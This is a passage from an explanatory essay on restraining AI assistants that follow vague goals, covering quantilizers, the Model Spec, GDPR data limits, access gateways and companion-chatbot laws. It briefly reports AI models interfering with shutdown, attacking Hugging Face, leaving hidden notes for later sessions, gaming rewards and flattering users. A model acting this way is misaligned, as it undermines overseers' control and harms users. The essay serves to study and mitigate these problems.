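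*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a faulty reward. One was a pinball game where a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring fraction *q* of human play. In all three tasks, they did better on the true objective than systems that maximised the faulty reward. They clearly beat simple imitation of people in only one task, and only at *q* = 0.01. In the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

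Carey also shows that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit to how far an action's true value can exceed its score. Without that limit, ranking by score may discard the best actions, and imitation may have a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

Language models already use a similar method, called best-of-*N* sampling. An app drafts *N* replies and sends the one with the highest score, which makes any given reply at most *N* times as likely as before. Best-of-20 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.05. Chai's chatbot chose its replies this way. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses how such selection affects true quality, which can rise at first and then fall as selection gets stronger. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-*N* sampling but lowers the scores of unusual replies, because a reward model is most likely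 to misjudge them.

### What OpenAI's written rules say

These methods change the training or the way a system picks its actions. Companies also write down how far their models may go beyond their instructions, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the core of the Model Spec is a "chain of command", which determines whose instructions apply when those of OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict. This supplies some of the priorities that a vague directive leaves out.

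According to the document, a model working as an agent should also fill in details that its instructions leave open, while carefully controlling its side effects in the real world. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) adds that the assistant should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's goals and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This is close to the value-of-information rule, under which a question is useful only if the answer could change the action.

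In a section called "No other objectives", OpenAI commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This commitment about training addresses rewards for engagement, but a model could still learn to prolong conversations from another reward, such as immediate approval. "Non-beneficial" also has to be interpreted, and the user's two readings of "better" would disagree about whether her hour of company was beneficial.

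There is little public evidence on whether models follow these rules. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that OpenAI tested its models with prompts written by AI systems and reviewed by experts. Compliance had improved since the previous May, though OpenAI acknowledged room for improvement. This was the company's own early test of compliance with the whole Model Spec, so it provides little evidence about unrequested goals in particular.

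Other evidence is less reassuring. GPT-5 sometimes interfered with shutdown in Schlatter and colleagues' trials. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't control their side effects, although they were taking a hacking test and may not have been typical of OpenAI's released models.

### What each method costs

Most of these methods can be made stricter or looser, and developers have to choose how much usefulness to give up:

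| Method | What developers can adjust | Loosest setting | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | Length and permitted sources | The vague directive again | One approved action at a time |
| Asking | How much a question counts as a nuisance | Never asks | Asks about everything |
| MONA | How many steps ahead training looks | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Only steps the overseer understands |
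| Path-specific objective | What counts as delicate | Ordinary training | No credit for lasting effects |
| Attainable utility preservation | λ | No penalty | The agent does nothing |
| Quantilizer | *q* | Always picks the top-scoring ordinary action | Imitates people |

Giving the assistant a bounded task is the easiest option to try because it needs no new training, but it also reduces the assistant's helpfulness the most. Asking the user to clarify the directive takes some patience on their part and probably suits a directive with only two plausible readings. Path-specific objectives would interfere least with ordinary advice, if anyone could model the user well enough to apply them. With MONA and quantilizers, a system mainly loses unusual plans. An assistant that helps people get to bed on time may not need many of those, but an AI system for scientific research would lose far more without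 them.

A company that looks only at its own measure of success could easily overestimate how much these methods hurt performance. In the coding experiment, MONA scored lower on the measured reward but did better on the tests that counted. Carroll and colleagues' penalised recommender likewise lost engagement but served users' original tastes far better. To compare the methods fairly, a developer needs a measure that played no part in training, such as sleep data from a tracker the assistant can't access.

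## Limiting the data a system may keep and the ways it may hold users

Changing what an assistant optimises works only if its developers have understood its incentives. Limits on access and storage don't depend on that understanding. An assistant without access to the user's diary can't read it, whether an instruction, a habit or a calculation led it to try.

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, already limits the processing of personal data, whatever the reason for it. It places its duties on the "controller", the person or body that determines why and how to process the data. If an assistant starts keeping notes that nobody requested, the company that runs it is presumably still responsible for them. Processing includes consulting and using data as well as storing it, so even opening the diary counts as processing.

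### No limit without a purpose

Article 5 of the GDPR contains three principles that bear directly on data collection and data retention:

- **Purpose limitation.** A company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them.
- **Data minimisation.** The data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what those purposes make necessary.
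- **Storage limitation.** The company may keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require, with exceptions for archives, research and statistics.

Data minimisation and storage limitation both depend on the purpose of the data. Until someone specifies that purpose, nobody can work out which data is necessary or when it is no longer needed.

| Purpose | Data it needs | When the need ends |
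|---|---|---|
| Remind the user of her chosen bedtime until 1 December | The bedtime and her time zone | 1 December |
| Help her sleep better | Her hours and habits, perhaps her health and worries | When she sleeps well enough, if anyone defines that |
| Help her live better | Almost anything might qualify | At no point in her life |

A company with the purpose in the last row could keep everything forever and still claim to respect minimisation and storage limitation. Any objection would have to rest on purpose limitation, and European regulators have long treated such purposes as too vague.

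The main guidance on purpose limitation is Opinion 03/2013 of the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that advised on EU law before the GDPR. The Working Party's press release on the Opinion, *European data protection authorities clarify principle of purpose limitation* (2013), presents the principle as a way to honour the expectations people usually have about how the data they hand over will be used. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Opinion lists "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" as usually not specific enough without more detail. "Helping people live better" is broader than any of these purposes.

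The Opinion interprets the law that preceded the GDPR, but *The GDPR fundamental principles*, from Sweden's data protection authority (IMY), gives much the same examples for the GDPR itself. The reason it gives is that people can't judge what processing for such broad purposes might involve.

A company may still describe its product in broad terms. Hogan Lovells' *Article 29 Working Party gives new guidance* explains that how much detail a stated purpose needs depends on the context, and that the Opinion accepts "layered" notices, which give a short statement first and the details after it. So the company can tell its assistant to "help people live better" as long as it separately specifies what it will use each kind of data for.

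Necessity is also a stricter test than the value of information. In the earlier storage example, the user's notes were worth keeping only because six unlikely uses added up. If only one of those uses fits the purpose for which the company collected the notes, the other five do not count, and the notes are not worth keeping.

Companies sometimes want to use old data for a new purpose. For example, the company behind a sleep assistant might want to use a user's notes to sell her a mattress. Unless she consents or a law allows it, Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires the company to consider whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The factors include the link between the purposes, the context in which the data was collected, its sensitivity, the possible consequences for the user and any safeguards. The user shared her notes to get help sleeping, and they may reveal something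 about her health. The mattress plan would probably fail even if the company encrypted the notes, because she still wouldn't expect them to be used for sales.

### What the EU may change

As of December 2026, Article 5 of the GDPR still applies in its original wording. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the regulation in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can start only after it agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the journalist Tomas Rudl (2026) expected that to happen in February.

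Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, scientific research already counts as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. A note from the presidency of the Council of the EU proposes to amend the rule to make clear that a company reusing data for research needs no further compatibility test. It would also define scientific research by principles such as independence, contribution to the public interest and verifiable results. Under a draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a company could not meet the definition just by declaring that it is doing research. Experiments on how to bring users back more often would have trouble qualifying.

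The most disputed proposal is Article 88 bis, which concerns the legal grounds for processing data. A company can process data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest". European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* explains that the company must currently define its interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and show that the user's rights don't override it. Nobody can test whether processing is necessary for an interest stated in broad or shifting terms. The new article would recognise developing and operating AI as a legitimate interest that a company may pursue.

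The privacy group noyb objects that the law would then approve of a technology regardless of its purpose, as The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports. Noyb also reads the text as presuming that a company's interest outweighs the user's rights. The European Law Blog analysis, based on the 2 October version, more cautiously finds that the three-part test would survive but that lawmakers would settle part of it in advance. That seems the better reading, but it is still a reason for concern, because "operating an AI system" describes the use of someone's data even less precisely than "helping her live better" does. However, Article 5 would still require a specific purpose.

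Another proposed exemption covers health data and other sensitive data that companies process while developing or running AI. The May draft limited it to data that ends up in a dataset or model incidentally, and explicitly excluded sensitive data contained in users' prompts. The October position adds safeguards to the exemption, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

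The Council also wants a new Article 25a on data with the direct identifiers removed. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the same data could count as personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. An assistant's notes would still be personal data for a company that can link them to a user's account.

### Turning the principles into access rules

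A written purpose doesn't stop a model from opening a file, and even direct instructions to use less data worked only partly in the GapLeak experiments. The principle of least privilege, an older remedy from security engineering, limits a program to the access its current job requires.

For an assistant, developers can put a separate program between the model and the user's data. This gateway holds the passwords. The model sends it a request, and the gateway checks the request against a list of permissions for the current task, returns only the permitted fields and records what it returned. A permission for one task might look like this:

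```
purpose:  book one doctor's appointment
source:   calendar, free and busy times only
period:   the next 14 days
action:   read
expires:  when the clinic confirms, or after 48 hours
```

The model must not be able to set its own permissions. The user can grant them, or the company can prepare a standard set for each type of task. Asking the user every time would soon wear her out. The Council's May draft describes the same problem with cookie banners, where people who refuse are asked again at every visit and may agree just to make the requests stop. The draft calls for companies to respect a refusal for a certain period, and an assistant could follow the same rule when a user declines to share her diary.

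Write access also needs limits, because an assistant without its own memory could leave itself notes in a calendar entry's description or a draft email, much like the agents that had the chance to leave hidden notes for later sessions.

Each stored note can include its purpose, its source and an expiry date. The storage system should set that date, because a model that can rewrite notes could otherwise extend it. For example, if notes last 30 days and the assistant copies each one on day 29, the information never expires. Similarly, if the assistant reads ten messages and writes "she is worried about money", that summary should expire no later than the messages do.

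Deleting expired data doesn't remove it from a model that has already been trained on it. The May draft acknowledges that removing sensitive data from a trained model may require re-engineering the model or be impossible, so a company that promises to delete task data should keep it out of training.

Users can check some of this themselves if they can see each note, where it came from and when it will expire, and can correct or delete it. The list may not show everything the system remembers, though. After OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, the product drew on saved memories, which users could read and delete one at a time. It also drew on past chats, but it didn't list what it used from them. A user who deleted a saved memory could leave the same fact in an old chat.

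Deletion can also fail for reasons outside the product. In May 2025, during the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a US court ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the obligation lasted until late September. Not collecting the data is the surest protection against such orders.

### Booking a medical appointment

Suppose the user asks the assistant to book a doctor's appointment about her insomnia within the next two weeks. The purpose is now specific, so the developers can decide what the assistant needs:

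| Data | What the assistant may do | When it must forget |
|---|---|---|
| Free and busy times for two weeks | Read | When the clinic confirms |
| Name, date of birth, patient number | Pass to the clinic | When the clinic confirms |
| Reason for the visit | Pass on the words she approves | When the clinic confirms |
| Time, place and booking reference | Keep for reminders and changes | The day after the appointment |
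| "Prefers mornings" | Keep if she agrees to it | When she deletes it, or after a year |
| Titles of calendar entries, messages, sleep diary | Nothing | Never obtains them |

Another developer might reasonably choose different retention periods. The system has to keep the booking reference after making the booking because the clinic may cancel, but it doesn't have to keep the patient number, since the user can supply it again.

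Even the bare booking, "Tuesday, 10:00, sleep clinic", is plausibly health data under the GDPR, whose definition includes information about the provision of health care that reveals something about a person's health. Article 9 forbids processing such data unless an exception applies. The most obvious exception here is the user's explicit consent "for one or more specified purposes", so the company again needs a definite purpose. Her consent to this booking wouldn't cover adding insomnia to a permanent profile.

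Under the broad directive, the assistant would have a reason to keep far more, because the appointment and whatever the doctor tells her are both evidence about what would help her live better. It might ask the next evening how the visit went, which would add to its notes and give her a reason to come back. Under the narrow task, the assistant would no longer have the appointment in memory by then. If she wants a follow-up question, she can ask for one as a new task with its own permissions.

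The restrictions sometimes get in the way. Suppose the clinic offers three slots, each with an independent 50% chance of clashing with something in her calendar. All three will clash one time in eight. An assistant that could read the titles might see that one clash is only a gym class and book over it, but an assistant that sees only free and busy times has to ask her. One extra question in every eight bookings seems a fair trade for keeping every other entry private.

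If a user asks for "the same doctor as last time" six months after an appointment, the assistant will have no record of who that was. But the appointment is still in her calendar, and she can let the assistant look up that one entry. In this design, long-term records stay in the user's own files, and the assistant gets temporary access when it needs them.

The company may also need to prove what its system did, because Article 5(2) makes it responsible for demonstrating compliance. The gateway's log can provide that proof without copying the data, for example by recording that the assistant read free and busy times at 9:14 but not what those times were.

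### Laws on companion chatbots

No comparable set of principles limits how a chatbot may keep its users. American laws on companion chatbots mainly require warnings and emergency plans.

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for products such as customer-service bots. As enacted, it requires operators to:

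- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person could be misled;
- maintain a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images.

People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on crisis referrals and protocols, but not on engagement.

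New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires a protocol for suicidal users and a reminder to all users, including adults, that they are not talking to a human, given at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The law's definition of a companion combines several behaviours that an assistant with a vague directive might develop by itself: remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant built as a general helper might therefore become a regulated companion by learning these behaviours.

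Neither law would do much for the user who talks to the assistant for an hour every evening, because she never reaches the three-hour mark. The laws also don't forbid the company from rewarding return visits or the assistant from begging her to stay. An early version of the California bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill.

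Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is a technique's objective or only its effect, so it could cover behaviour that a model picked up in training without anyone intending it. But keeping a user talking for one more minute after they say goodbye is unlikely to count as significant harm.

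Developers could go further than these laws without changing the model's training. They could end the conversation after one reply to a goodbye, or send notifications only at times the user has chosen. They could also let users take their notes to a competing service. An assistant with two years of data about a user is hard to replace, so data retention can itself keep a user who would otherwise leave. The GDPR gives people a right to receive, in a portable form, the data they have provided. European regulators have interpreted this as excluding what a company infers about them, so the right would not cover the assistant's own conclusions.

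### What companies say about engagement

OpenAI's commitment in its Model Spec not to optimise for "non-beneficial time-on-site" does not cover return visits. In an August 2025 post about what it optimises ChatGPT for, the company wrote that it cares less about time spent than about whether users do what they came to do. It said that it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that the product is useful. In the same post, it announced reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

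Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because Claude is good for them. When the company announced a month later that Claude would carry no advertising, it argued that adverts would create an incentive to maximise how long people use Claude and how often they return. Subscriptions create a weaker version of that incentive, since people cancel services they rarely use.

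To check whether a company follows these stated policies, an outsider would need to know which figures it uses to reward a model, choose between versions and set targets for staff. A little of this is public for OpenAI. After it withdrew the overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that small live tests had looked favourable. A New York Times investigation that November reported that users in those tests had been more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI chose. It also reported that OpenAI had set an internal target in October 2025 of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

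The reported target doesn't contradict the August post, which mentions return visits, and every company wants more customers. But the target gave people inside OpenAI a reason to prefer versions that bring users back, even if no training reward measured return visits directly. Less is public about the usage figures Anthropic relies on, so its statement is harder to check, though that isn't evidence for or against it.

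Outsiders can check a system's behaviour more easily than a company's internal measures. De Freitas and colleagues' audit of how apps respond when users say goodbye needed only ordinary access to the apps. A regulator could repeat it after every update, though it wouldn't show what the company rewards.

### What the limits cost and what they miss

Memory has benefits for users. Someone who has explained a painful family history once may not want to explain it again, and an assistant that forgets an allergy could give dangerous advice. Article 5 allows for this because it requires data to be adequate for its purpose as well as limited to what that purpose requires. An assistant that plans meals needs to remember the allergy for as long as it does so.

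The time a user loses when an assistant forgets her details depends on how often it needs them. Suppose she takes two minutes to repeat them. If the assistant books four appointments a year for her, she loses eight minutes a year. If it advises her on sleep every evening and forgets everything each time, she loses about twelve hours a year. A long memory is much easier to justify in the second case, and developers could set expiry dates for stored data accordingly.

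Tight limits can also make an assistant worse at its job. A gateway would block some useful facts that nobody anticipated, though it wouldn't make agents refuse harmless requests, as AgentDAM's privacy instructions sometimes did. The assistant in the appointment example could recover by asking, but during an overnight task there may be no one to ask. Developers would then have to grant more access beforehand or accept that the task sometimes fails.

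A more basic problem with storage limits is that a model can infer a great deal from the current conversation. If a user writes at midnight that the house has been quiet since March, the assistant may conclude that she lives alone and is lonely. It needs no stored history to do this, and it may leave nothing to delete afterwards. A long message from a real user could also contain the kind of hints that Williams and colleagues' models learned to exploit.

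The GDPR addresses such inferences through its definition of profiling, which covers automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate or predict someone's behaviour, health or interests. The definition doesn't require the company to store the result. Purpose limitation could therefore rule out using a user's loneliness to prolong the conversation, even where the assistant may use it to suggest calling a friend. This distinction is hard to enforce because both replies rest on the same inference and the gateway's log would be identical. A tester would have to compare how the assistant says goodnight to users who seem lonely and to users who don't.
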